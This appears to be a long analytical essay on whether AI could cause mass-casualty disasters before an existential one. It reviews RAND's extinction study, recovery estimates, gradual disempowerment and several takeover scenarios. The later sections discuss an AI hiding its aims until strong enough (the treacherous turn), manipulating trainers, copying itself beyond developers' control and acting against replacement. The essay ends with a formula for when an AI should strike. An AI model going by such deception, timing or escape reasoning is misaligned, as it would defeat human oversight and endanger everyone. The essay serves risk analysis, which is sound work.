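The need for human workers is much less of an obstacle to taking control than to causing extinction, since an AI that rules over living people can have them maintain its hardware. The shared-obstacles argument therefore supports a narrow capability range between a large attack and loss of control better than it supports one between a large attack and extinction. Even for extinction, the need for workers wouldn't deter an AI that was indifferent to its own survival, or a human group that wanted everyone dead.

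A second difficulty is that AI abilities are uneven. In the discussion below Harms (2025), *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier argues that taking over the world involves problems that intelligence alone may not solve. The biologists she has consulted are very sceptical that an AI could carry out the bioengineering in takeover scenarios without many rounds of slow real-world experiments. She suspects there are also limits to how well an AI could persuade people and predict their behaviour. An AI with superhuman hacking skills could therefore get money and computers easily but still be unable to do the laboratory work. Collier expects a "pretty huge range" of AIs that surpass human experts but can't take over single-handedly.

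The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom Mowshowitz quotes, makes a related objection. He argues that a takeover story requires many unlikely steps, and that they are very unlikely to all succeed. Mowshowitz replies that the AI in the book doesn't depend on a single chain of steps, because it tries several routes at once and has backup plans. If a plan has six steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of success, it works about 12 per cent of the time. With two independent ways to complete each step, it works about 57 per cent of the time.

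But a backup is useful only if the first failure doesn't expose the AI. People who caught it stealing money would probably search for it, which would make every later step harder. Mowshowitz doubts that they would shut down the server farms at the first sign of trouble. In effect, he and Marcus disagree about how well people would respond, which matters as much here as the AI's ability.

The argument also mostly doesn't apply to misuse, since a terrorist doesn't need the AI to escape, earn money or resist shutdown. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a terrorist using AI to create a biological weapon that "decimates the population". They think any disaster that could serve as a warning would almost have to come from "a much dumber AI" than one capable of killing every human. On their account, then, the range is wide if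 the lesser disaster is misuse and the greater one is an AI takeover. They reply that people might draw the wrong lesson from such a disaster, which concerns how useful the warning would be.

### Would there be dangerous systems that people could still beat?

Several reviewers have asked why Yudkowsky and Soares leave no stage between AI that is too weak to kill everyone and AI that is certain to succeed. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* considers two possible explanations. The first is that recursive self-improvement might take an AI through the intermediate stage too quickly for that stage to matter. The reviewer finds this threatening but points out that the book's story doesn't unfold that way. The second is that an AI would wait until it was sure to win. The reviewer rejects this because an AI of roughly human intelligence could misjudge its chances, as humans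 often do.

Alexander objects that the story removes the intermediate stage by inventing a technology. Sable's developers have found a way to make it much smarter by running it on more chips at once, so one AI "suddenly flips from safe to dangerous at a specific moment". Without this technology, Alexander would expect many competing AIs to improve gradually over years. He has argued with the authors about this before and still doesn't understand why they expect such a sudden change.

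The philosopher Will MacAskill also thinks the book relies on a sudden jump in capability, according to Mowshowitz's summary of his review. But in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he guesses that once AI fully automates AI research, the field will make three to five years of progress in one year. He puts the probability of a much larger acceleration at 10 to 20 per cent. At his central estimate, a range that takes 24 months to cross at the old pace would take five to eight months. He puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1 and 40 per cent, and asks how anyone can be sure that all the safety work people do before then, with help from AIs of about human level, will be insufficient.

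Yudkowsky told Collier that his case doesn't need a fast takeoff, meaning rapid and sharp progress from subhuman to superhuman ability. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms, who works at MIRI, defends Yudkowsky by pointing out that Sable does not become vastly superintelligent until humanity has already lost control. Harms agrees that studying weaker AIs is useful, and that people might even learn something from one that tried to take over and failed. But they would still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. He compares this to having only one chance to deflect an asteroid, when people already know a lot about spacecraft but everyone dies if they miss.

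Collier answers that if Sable is only a stronger version of today's models, what people learn from controlling those models should help them control Sable. If Sable is so different that those lessons no longer apply, Collier says, the scenario relies on the discontinuity that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims not to need. One commenter replied that Sable's predecessors already had similar thoughts about escaping but couldn't act on them. The commenter thinks every safeguard fails at some level of intelligence, however gradually AI gets there. Collier thinks this depends on the particular AI and safeguard.

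The reviewers have the better case that dangerous but beatable systems are likely to exist, and the book's defenders hardly contest it. Harms discusses such systems himself. Mowshowitz, who mostly agrees with the book, writes in his *Book Review* that "we can probably muddle through" the problems of AI that falls short of superintelligence. In the LessWrong discussion of *More Was Possible*, a commenter quotes a line from the book's supplement that thresholds "don't matter all that much" to its argument. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on the claim that success with beatable systems won't carry over to the first unbeatable one, which could be true even if the range is wide and takes many years to cross.

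### Which thresholds move closer together

For an AI acting alone, the argument from non-proportional harm shows that the capability needed to kill a few thousand people is close to the capability needed to cause extinction only if harm rises extremely steeply near the top of the capability scale. The comparison with primates doesn't establish that it does.

If a self-spreading weapon outpaces the response to it, an attacker needs about the same capability to kill millions of people as to kill thousands. The attacker may also be able to kill hundreds of millions, but causing extinction would require much more capability.

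An AI would need similar levels of capability to kill millions on its own and to take permanent control, because the two share obstacles. But none of the three arguments shows that helping a terrorist start a pandemic requires nearly as much capability as an AI takeover.

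## Arguments that killing everyone is far harder than killing millions

The main argument for a wide range concerns the people an attack would miss:

1. To kill ten million people, an attacker has to reach about an eighth of one per cent of the world's population.
2. To kill everyone, an attacker also has to reach people who live in remote places or have gone into hiding, and keep going until too few are left to recover.
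3. This takes abilities that killing millions doesn't, so AI could be capable of a catastrophe long before it is capable of extinction.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND Corporation study by Michael Vermeer and his colleagues Lathrop and Moon, examines the second step. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer gives their hypothesis as the claim that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. To try to disprove it, they took three dangers often called existential (nuclear war, pathogens and climate change) and worked out what an AI would have to do to kill every human with each. They didn't ask whether an AI would want to, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

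RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. People are too numerous and too spread out for the warheads to hit them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, but this is limited evidence that people would survive, because nobody knows how much ash it would take to starve everyone.

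If RAND is right, an AI able to start a nuclear war could kill a large part of humanity, but even a far more capable AI couldn't kill everyone with the same warheads. In a nuclear war, the limit is the size of the arsenal, which can change. The world had around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s.

Starting such a war is also difficult. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), RAND concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons because command systems have strict safeguards. This could change if governments made AI part of the decision to launch, or if an AI gained unauthorised access.

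By contrast, a commission of the medical journal The Lancet in October 2026 named nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI as the only two of its 17 global threats with "extinction potential" this century, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. The commission argues that famine after a nuclear war would affect every region, even those far from the fighting. But a famine can affect every region without killing everyone in any of them, since some people fish, farm for themselves or have stored food. The Lancet's editors call the likelihood of both dangers low, and the commission does not predict that either will happen, as Business Today's *Humanity’s 2100 survival warning* points out.

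RAND was less reassuring about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But he and his colleagues judged that someone could probably design pathogens with nearly 100 per cent lethality, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle would then be communities that isolated themselves once they saw what was happening. An AI would have to infect them or kill them in some other way. The team could not decide whether this was a likely route to extinction, but would not rule it out.

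According to RAND, ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move, to the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a large enough release could leave nowhere habitable. The amount needed is less than the mass of plastic the world produces in a year. RAND called this scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). RAND adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it, and that anyone attempting it would have to hide a huge industrial effort from international monitors.

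The study did not fully support the hypothesis, though it is best known for its scepticism. RAND nearly ruled out one of the three routes, left one open and found one physically possible. It also considered an attacker who combined methods, so that no single method would have to kill nearly everybody. For every route, it found that extinction could not happen by accident and would be extremely hard to cause on purpose.

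Describing one workable scenario would show that extinction is feasible, but failing to find one wouldn't rule extinction out, even with better data. A superintelligent AI might find a fourth route that the three RAND researchers had not considered.

### Which requirements a lesser attack shares

RAND identified four things that an AI would need on any of the three routes, and concluded that its attempt would fail if it lacked any of them. It would have to aim to cause extinction. It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or the means to launch missiles. It would have to hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed, and persuade people to help. And it would have to keep operating without human support, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

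RAND drew up the list for extinction only. An attack that killed millions would need much less of it:

| What extinction requires, according to RAND | An AI acting alone that kills millions | A person who uses AI to kill millions |
|---|---|---|
| The aim of extinction | Not needed | Not needed |
| Control of key physical systems | Needed, but perhaps only one system, for a short time | Often not needed, because people can do the physical work |
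| Persuasion and concealment | Needed until the attack begins | Mostly the person's job |
| Survival without human support | Not needed, because most people are still alive | Not needed |

The first requirement is a goal, so it makes extinction less likely but not harder to achieve. An AI without that goal could acquire it, or be given it by its user, without becoming more capable. The requirement therefore doesn't widen the capability range, though it is a good reason to expect fewer attempts at extinction than at smaller attacks.

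Killing everyone would take the same kinds of physical control and concealment as killing millions, but more of each. An AI that wanted to kill millions might need to deceive a few people for a few weeks. One that wanted to kill everyone would have to prepare on several continents at once, and each additional laboratory or accomplice would add a chance of discovery. Suppose each site has an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing the plan. An attack that needs three sites stays secret 86 per cent of the time, and one that needs fifty stays secret 8 per cent of the time. If better concealment cut the risk at each site to 0.3 per cent, the fifty-site attack would also stay secret 86 per cent of the time.

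The largest difference is that an AI would have to survive without human support to kill everyone, but not to kill millions. The AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story doesn't kill everyone at first, because it needs people to maintain its data centres. RAND says that an AI that killed its maintainers would stop running before it had killed everyone. In the pathogen scenario, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died, while the isolated communities would still be alive. Even an AI that didn't mind being destroyed would have to keep working for months or years after the collapse to kill the survivors.

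An AI could kill millions without aiming for extinction, even by accident. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema magazine essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, points out that AI in an automated nuclear strike system could kill millions through unexpected behaviour, and that a flawed, not very intelligent AI is more likely to do this than a superintelligent one. If so, the threshold for this kind of catastrophe may depend more on how much authority governments give AI than on advances in the technology. RAND's threshold for extinction, by contrast, requires an AI that can plan, deceive people and outlast them.

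### Checkpoints on the way to an economy without people

Richards and his co-authors, who are AI researchers at Canadian universities and Google, use the fourth requirement to argue that people would see extinction coming. An AI could do without humans only if machines ran the mines, shipping, power plants, chip factories, data centres and internet cables, and the logistics connecting them. The authors call the major steps towards this "checkpoints", where people could notice the danger growing and intervene. They expect the process to take a long time because robots improve more slowly than software, which can be copied almost instantly.

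An AI with autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction could kill very large numbers of people, but governments would first have to build systems that gave it that control, which is another checkpoint. The paper makes the same argument about the growth of AI's energy supply, since data centres "do not build themselves".

They consider the objection that an AI could manipulate people into building the power plants or deploying the weapons. They propose countering the manipulation that already exists, much as companies train staff to recognise phishing emails. This is the weakest part of the essay. Training people to resist today's scammers may help, but it gives little reason to think they could resist a system that is much more persuasive than any scammer. People who don't realise that an AI is influencing them will see no reason to stop at the checkpoint.

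To intervene at a checkpoint, people also have to see it as dangerous when they reach it. Automating a mine or a chip factory lowers a company's costs, and no single automated site makes humans unnecessary. The claim that each major step gives people an opportunity to intervene is right, but to intervene, someone would have to give up the profit from that step.

The essay's argument for a wide range, though, depends only on the observation that the automated economy doesn't exist yet and that killing millions doesn't require one. The argument holds even if nobody uses a single checkpoint. It would fail if companies automated most of the physical economy for ordinary commercial reasons, because an AI could then meet RAND's fourth requirement without becoming any more intelligent.

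### How few people could recover

RAND's conclusions depend on survivors being able to recover. Luisa Rodriguez examines this in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?* by asking what would happen in the generation after each of three disasters of increasing size.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of extinction within about a generation |
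|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, severe change in climate | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, temporary change in climate | Fairly unlikely |

The third case leaves as many survivors as RAND's hypothetical pathogen. Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to between 80,000 and 8,000, even with infrastructure and climate intact. She puts the minimum viable population, the number of people needed to keep enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, at only 100 to 1,000.

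Reducing the number of survivors from 800,000 to 8,000 adds about 0.01 per cent to the death toll, but it means killing 99 of every 100 people who lived through the first attack. These people would be the hardest to reach.

Rodriguez expects survivors to live at first on what the dead leave behind, such as food in shops and warehouses. This gives them between a year and a decade to learn to farm and fish. The obvious objection is that most people today have no idea how to do this, and she takes it seriously. In the nineteenth century the Franklin expedition, more than 100 fit and well-supplied men, died slowly in the Arctic while the local Inuit lived there successfully. But there are also one to two billion subsistence farmers, and even after a collapse she would expect at least a tenth of them to have the knowledge and resources to feed themselves. (That estimate is for the mildest of her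 three cases.)

She also notes that some 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Their population grew rapidly despite higher rates of several inherited diseases, which is good evidence that a small number of ancestors needn't doom a population genetically. But those 350 people lived among much larger societies with working farms and trade, so their example is poor evidence about life after a collapse.

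Her most useful argument is about how survivors would be distributed. If *n* separate groups each have an independent probability *p* of dying out, the probability that they all die out is *p*^*n*. Suppose 800,000 survivors live in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. The probability of extinction is then 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. It rises to 45 per cent with 80 such groups (80,000 survivors) and to 92 per cent with 8 (8,000 survivors).

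Rodriguez acknowledges that the result depends on the groups' fates being independent. A drought or local outbreak kills one group and spares the rest, but an AI that kept searching for survivors would threaten all of them at once. If there is a 20 per cent chance that such an AI is still operating and can find everyone, the probability of extinction is at least 20 per cent, whether there are 80 groups or 8,000.

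Her estimates therefore apply to an attack that ends, for example because a terrorist has used up his weapons or because the AI has shut down along with the power grid, but not to an AI that meets RAND's fourth requirement. They also leave out a second disaster, to which RAND warns a much smaller population would be far more vulnerable. Rodriguez calls her work a first step and reports spending only five to ten hours on one part of it, so the exact figures deserve little weight. It seems much safer to conclude that many thousands of scattered people would be hard to eliminate with a single blow, since humans lived in small groups without modern technology for most of their history.

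### Do wars and epidemics get rarer fast enough?

We can also estimate how far extinction lies beyond a large catastrophe by looking at how often disasters of each size have happened. In the mid-twentieth century the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson noticed that the sizes of wars follow a regular pattern, with many small wars and a few enormous ones. Statisticians describe such a pattern with a power law, in which the frequency of events that kill at least *x* people is proportional to *x*^(−*a*). The smaller *a* is, the more slowly this frequency falls as *x* increases.

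*Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (Clauset, 2018) analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Its results imply that *a* is about a half for the larger wars, so a war with ten times as many battle deaths is about a third as frequent. If wars with ten million deaths happen once a century, a war that killed all eight billion people would have 800 times as many deaths and be about 28 times rarer (the square root of 800), so it would happen about once every 2,800 years. On this reasoning, extinction is not very far from the disasters of the twentieth century.

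However, the same curve implies a war with 80 billion deaths about every 8,900 years, although there aren't that many people. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb dealt with this problem in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), a study of 72 epidemics, by using a method that keeps the death toll below the world's population. They still found that the largest epidemics dominate the risk. But their method can't provide evidence about nearly total death tolls, because no war or epidemic on record has killed even half of humanity, and nobody would be left to record an extinction.

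There are also reasons to expect the pattern to break before it reaches everyone. Wars usually end when one side gives up, long before everyone on that side is dead. Epidemics slow down as they run out of people to infect. Neither process is directed at the people who are hardest to reach, as an attempt at extinction would have to be. However, the historical record may be too short to include the worst possible natural disasters. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, cites past cataclysms that might have wiped out humans had they happened now, and describes the whole subject as deeply uncertain.

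Also, the curves measure frequency, while a harm threshold measures capability. A war that kills ten million people doesn't require smarter generals than one that kills one million. At most, the historical pattern suggests that no natural barrier separates a disaster that kills thousands from one that kills tens of millions. This fits the argument that self-spreading weapons bring those thresholds together. But the pattern can't be extended to killing the last few hundred thousand people, which is what matters for RAND's argument.

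### An AI that takes control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works to raise awareness of extinction risks, replied to RAND that an AI wouldn't have to attack everyone directly. It argued that an AI could first take control, which would require far fewer deaths than extinction. Once humans could no longer resist, the AI could kill them by any means and take as long as it wanted.

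The Observatory's example for the first stage is the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. The bombs killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population of nine million, and the Netherlands surrendered. The same share of the world's population today would be about a million people. The Observatory adds that an AI might need even less force if it could manipulate people's beliefs through the media, or steal money and hire people to do its physical work.

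If control is permanent, the second stage is hard to fault. RAND assessed only direct attacks, in which survivors are safe because they can isolate themselves and because the AI's own infrastructure fails afterward. An AI in control could keep people alive to run the power plants and build the machines that would replace them. It could search for isolated communities over decades, or slowly cut off the food supply. It could therefore meet RAND's fourth requirement after taking over, and would need no advanced weapon. However hard a direct attack would be, the capability threshold for extinction can't be much higher than the threshold for permanent control.

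The first stage is much less secure. The bombing of Rotterdam shows that a small death toll can be enough to make a country surrender, but Germany had already invaded with an army that was defeating the Dutch, and it threatened to bomb other cities. An AI that killed a million people without comparable forces might provoke a war instead of a surrender. German control also lasted only five years, because other countries kept fighting. An AI would have to subdue every country that could destroy its data centres, and then stay in power permanently. It would not have unlimited time if people had a realistic chance of retaking control.

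The Observatory also argues that an AI could hire people to do work that RAND expected would require capable robots. RAND had allowed for human help in preparing and carrying out an attack, but the difficulty it identified comes afterwards, when the hired workers are dead or fleeing and money buys nothing. Hiring people would work well for an AI that took control of a functioning society instead of destroying it.

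RAND is right that killing everyone in a direct attack would take far more than killing millions, but as the Observatory points out, this doesn't settle how capable an AI would have to be to end humanity. For an AI acting alone, that depends on how hard it is to gain permanent control, which RAND did not try to estimate. The Observatory's argument applies much less to a terrorist group that wants everyone dead. Unless its members could first take over the world themselves, they would still have to find the isolated communities while their own supplies ran out and society collapsed around them.

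## Existential outcomes that do not require killing everyone

A permanent loss of human control is an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies, so the capability threshold for existential harm could be lower than the threshold for killing ten million people. Humans could lose control if an AI seized power, if people gradually handed power to AI, or if a smaller disaster left the world unable to contain the next dangerous AI.

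### Seizing power compared with killing millions

An AI that wants control has to defeat its opponents, stay in power and prevent anyone from building a rival, whereas an attacker that only wants to kill millions can succeed even if people destroy it afterwards. But the AI doesn't need a pathogen or a nuclear arsenal to take control, and it may not have to kill many people. In April 1974 Portuguese officers overthrew a dictatorship in a day with only a handful of deaths, because few soldiers would fight for the old government. Taking power this way doesn't guarantee keeping it, though, and Portugal had an elected government about two years later.

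In what Sotala calls the "wars of the desperate AIs", weak systems attack humanity because stronger rivals may soon act. Mass killing comes first in this scenario. One such system might be good at designing pathogens and bad at everything else. It could kill ten million people before anyone contained it, without coming close to ruling the survivors.

In another of his scenarios, the AI gains control first. Google lets an AI adviser guide its strategy and grows more powerful as a result. The adviser nudges Google into increasingly questionable actions, while code that people struggle to understand quietly sabotages other developers' AI projects. Google becomes the dominant world power, with the AI effectively in charge. The adviser must be very good at strategy, persuasion and programming, but it needs no laboratory skills. If its developers had kept dangerous biology out of its training,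 it might be unable to kill even a thousand people with a pathogen.

For this scenario to narrow the range, Google would have to keep following the advice after it became suspicious, governments would have to be unable or unwilling to intervene, and the AI would have to keep control once people found out. Sotala assumes that the company has become too powerful to stop. This is the hardest part to believe, since even the richest company operates in countries whose police can enter its data centres. However, the scenario shows that safeguards against biological weapons can raise the threshold for mass killing without raising the threshold for control.

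A small group of people could also use AI to take permanent power. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) suggests that autonomous armies and surveillance could give autocrats unprecedented power. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin considers lasting worldwide totalitarianism implausible, partly because totalitarian states are rare, though he describes his ratings as initial intuitions. The rarity of such states is also weak evidence, because past dictators depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, and AI might replace both.

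### Would an AI that took control kill everyone?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that an AI indifferent to people would kill them. It could use the energy in living things and in the sun, and it would have a reason to remove a species that might build a rival superintelligence. He compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. The horses that no longer had an economic use survived because some people liked them.

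Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied below the post that an AI would give up almost nothing by sparing people. He guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would delay the AI's industrial growth by about a month, and that killing everyone would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Even a very slight concern for people could outweigh that. He notes that humanity would spend a trillionth of its own resources, about $100 a year, on many things it hardly cares about. He still puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions at around 50 per cent, mainly because AIs might fight one another for resources and a weak AI might have to kill people to win.

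Soares answered that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because a single AI could probably gain a decisive advantage quickly. He also thinks that getting an AI to care about people even a little is almost as hard as giving it the right goals. An AI that cared about something roughly like humans might replace them with a version it preferred.

Ryan Greenblatt gives more detailed estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If AIs with goals their developers didn't intend took over, he thinks there would be about a 25 per cent chance of extinction:

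- Industrial growth that makes the Earth uninhabitable contributes about 15 percentage points.
- The takeover itself contributes about 5.
- An AI that actively wants people dead contributes about 4.

Greenblatt expects an average of 35 per cent of people to die in the cases without extinction. With a 25 per cent chance of extinction, the expected death toll is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half of humanity. These figures are rough guesses, and they depend heavily on his estimate that an AI would be about 85 per cent likely to have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. A commenter who accepts the general reasoning puts that likelihood at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, which would make extinction much more likely.

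The dispute is about what happens after humanity has lost control, so it doesn't change how much capability an existential catastrophe requires. It affects when people would die. Deaths from industrial growth would come too late to warn anyone. Greenblatt and Christiano both expect weaker AIs to kill more people to win, in which case mass killing could be part of the takeover. A much stronger AI might take control without killing anyone first. Neither kind of takeover requires a separate, smaller disaster beforehand.

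### Handing over control gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humanity could lose control without an AI seizing it. They argue that economies and governments broadly serve people because they depend on people. In the United States, labour income is about 60 per cent of GDP and consumer spending about 70 per cent. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

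AI could cause an existential outcome by outcompeting people at most jobs, including management, even if no AI planned a takeover or disobeyed. This probably takes more capability than helping a terrorist start a pandemic, since an AI that could do nearly all mental work could also do much of a virologist's work. But it may take less than killing millions without human help, because the AI wouldn't have to hide, steal resources or avoid being shut down. The capability range could therefore be negative when measured from mass killing by an AI acting alone.

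Suppose a country's economy grows by 20 per cent a year while AI takes over more of the work, so that workers' share of income, initially 60 per cent, halves every five years. Their total pay would still rise by about 4.5 per cent a year. Suppose also that a general strike can force the government to change course only while workers receive at least a quarter of all income. Workers would lose this power after a little over six years, when their total pay was about 30 per cent higher than at the start.

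If striking were the only way left for people to take back control, losing the ability to strike effectively would be the point of no return, and they would pass it during an economic boom. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people can remain wealthy while losing influence. They also describe absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford basic necessities. This could end in extinction, but the deaths might begin long after people had lost the ability to prevent them.

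However, Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating decisions does not by itself disempower people permanently, because they might keep the right to overrule or replace the systems. In the example, workers who could no longer strike might still elect a government with the power to shut down data centres. Gradual disempowerment would narrow the range only if people lost every realistic way of reversing it before a disaster persuaded them to try.

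Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would be so passive. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the problem but omit feedback that would slow it, such as organised resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's threatened workers are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform, worldwide loss of control less likely.

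Resistance would at least make it harder to pass the point of no return unnoticed. But Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and the Luddites lived when factories and armies still needed large numbers of people. In the example, a strike could work in the third year but not in the tenth. Differences between countries would help only if the countries that kept people in charge could withstand competition from those that didn't.

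A gradual transfer of power could also make a sudden takeover easier. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) notes that an AI that had slowly gained a great deal of power might then find a way to make itself far more powerful.

### Small harms that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a different gradual process, in which many smaller harms weaken society until one more shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. She contrasts this with the philosopher Toby Ord's view of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event.

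Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake media have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People who no longer trust what they read struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

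In Kasirzadeh's scenario, people might not notice society becoming too fragile to survive an attack that causes blackouts. The same attack might have been only an expensive emergency in a more stable society. As society weakens, an existential outcome requires less AI capability, so the range between catastrophic and existential harm narrows even if AI stops improving. For the existential threshold to fall as far as she suggests, though, the collapse has to be permanent. She explains how the crisis would spread much better than she explains why survivors could never rebuild.

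### When one disaster leads to a worse one

Sotala uses "global turbulence" to mean the disorder that a limited catastrophe could cause. This disorder could leave people unable to contain an AI that they could have contained before, even if civilisation doesn't collapse.

Bales gives several reasons why this might happen. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest. Repeated emergencies could use up money and staff, as Covid-19 did in Britain, where the health system had little spare capacity at the worst times. Wealthy people could protect themselves and feel less need to act, and disinformation could prevent everyone else from agreeing on what to do. An AI would then need less capability to take over, particularly if people had already given AI systems a lot of power.

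In Martin's scenario, which could be the first disaster, hackers backed by a rogue state release an adaptive computer virus into another country's financial system. The virus spreads through the AI systems that banks, hospitals and armed forces use. Tens of millions of people lose access to their money and essential services, and recovery is slow.

Now suppose that ten AI projects follow, each with a 5 per cent chance of producing an AI that escapes, and that any escaped AI people fail to contain takes permanent control. If people can normally contain 95 per cent of escaped AIs, the risk from all ten projects is about 2.5 per cent. If the disaster reduces that share to 60 per cent, the risk is about 18 per cent, even though none of the AIs has become more capable. We can therefore infer little about the danger after the disaster from the width of the capability range before it.

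But a disaster on this scale would also disrupt AI development, which depends on electricity and investment. If only one of the ten projects survived, the risk would be 2 per cent, slightly lower than without the disaster. A limited catastrophe therefore makes an existential one more likely only if it damages people's ability to contain AI much more than it damages AI development. Governments might also respond with stricter rules. Bales acknowledges this possibility but sets it aside because he is exploring how things could go badly wrong. Martin considers this kind of social decay highly plausible but sees no obvious path from it to existential catastrophe, except through the spread of dangerous weapons.

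### Societies have recovered before

History gives good reason to doubt that a limited disaster would become permanent. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population, and Europe recovered. Germany and Japan were prosperous democracies within a few decades of their destruction in the Second World War. Kasirzadeh considers this objection and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected than past civilisations, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as Covid-19 did.

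Covid-19 is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly. It provides little evidence that the damage would be permanent, since world output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020 and grew by about 6 per cent in 2021. Sienicki and Sienicki add that recovery doesn't require rebuilding today's institutions or technologies. Survivors might live very differently and still control their future.

The objection is less convincing if another dangerous AI could appear during the recovery. Suppose institutions need five years to recover, and AIs that they are too weak to contain appear at random, once every ten years on average. The chance that at least one appears before the institutions recover is then about 39 per cent. If such AIs appear once a year on average, the chance is over 99 per cent.

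## Whether an AI would act before it could win

A wide capability range means that AI could cause a lesser disaster long before it could cause an existential one, but it does not mean that it will. An AI that wanted control but knew it was still too weak to take it would have good reason not to cause a disaster yet. It could behave well throughout the whole range, so the first harm anyone noticed might be its takeover.

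### The treacherous turn

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, cooperates better as it gets smarter, and strikes without warning once it is strong enough. People can switch off or retrain a weak AI that reveals hostile aims, so it would gain nothing by revealing them early. Good behaviour in tests is therefore poor evidence that an AI capable of this strategy is safe, because it would behave well whether or not it meant to strike later.

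Bostrom also describes less obvious versions. An AI might not care about surviving if it expected its programmers to replace it with a system that had similar goals. It could then malfunction in a way that gave them false confidence in their next design. The AI also doesn't have to be hostile from the start. If its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, it might at first give helpful answers and earn money. Once it is smart enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better, it might hide the idea until nobody can stop it.

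*Without specific countermeasures* applies similar reasoning to a hypothetical model called Alex, which understands how people train it and what they want to see. While humans are in control, Alex earns the most reward by always appearing safe and secretly manipulating people in some cases where they judge badly. On this account, training could teach an AI to look safe even if it had not planned a takeover.

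### Reasons to act early

Sotala argues that even a superintelligent AI might not wait until it was sure to win. In his "wars of the desperate AIs", fear of rivals drives weak systems to act. The same fear would apply to two AIs that could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. Each should act when its overall chance of success is highest, which could be when that chance is still slim. He says the capability at which an AI would stop cooperating could be anywhere from very low to very high, depending on its goals and assets and those of its rivals.

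An AI might also expect its developers to replace it. If its successor will have different goals, the AI loses its chance when the developers shut it down, so it may try a plan that will probably fail rather than do nothing. If the successor will share its goals, as in Bostrom's example, the AI can wait.

Sotala's other reason is that an AI may want much less than world domination. It might only want to act more freely, or to be able to defeat a takeover attempt by a stronger AI. Copying itself to a computer that its developers don't control would require far less capability than taking over the world, so it might try this as soon as it could. Such an attempt could warn people about AI takeover without killing anyone.

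### Comparing now with later

Suppose that failure costs the AI everything it wants. Let p(now) be its chance of success if it acts today, p(later) its chance if it waits, and *r* the chance that it loses the opportunity by waiting, for example because a rival acts first. It should act now only if

p(now) > (1 − *r*) × p(later).

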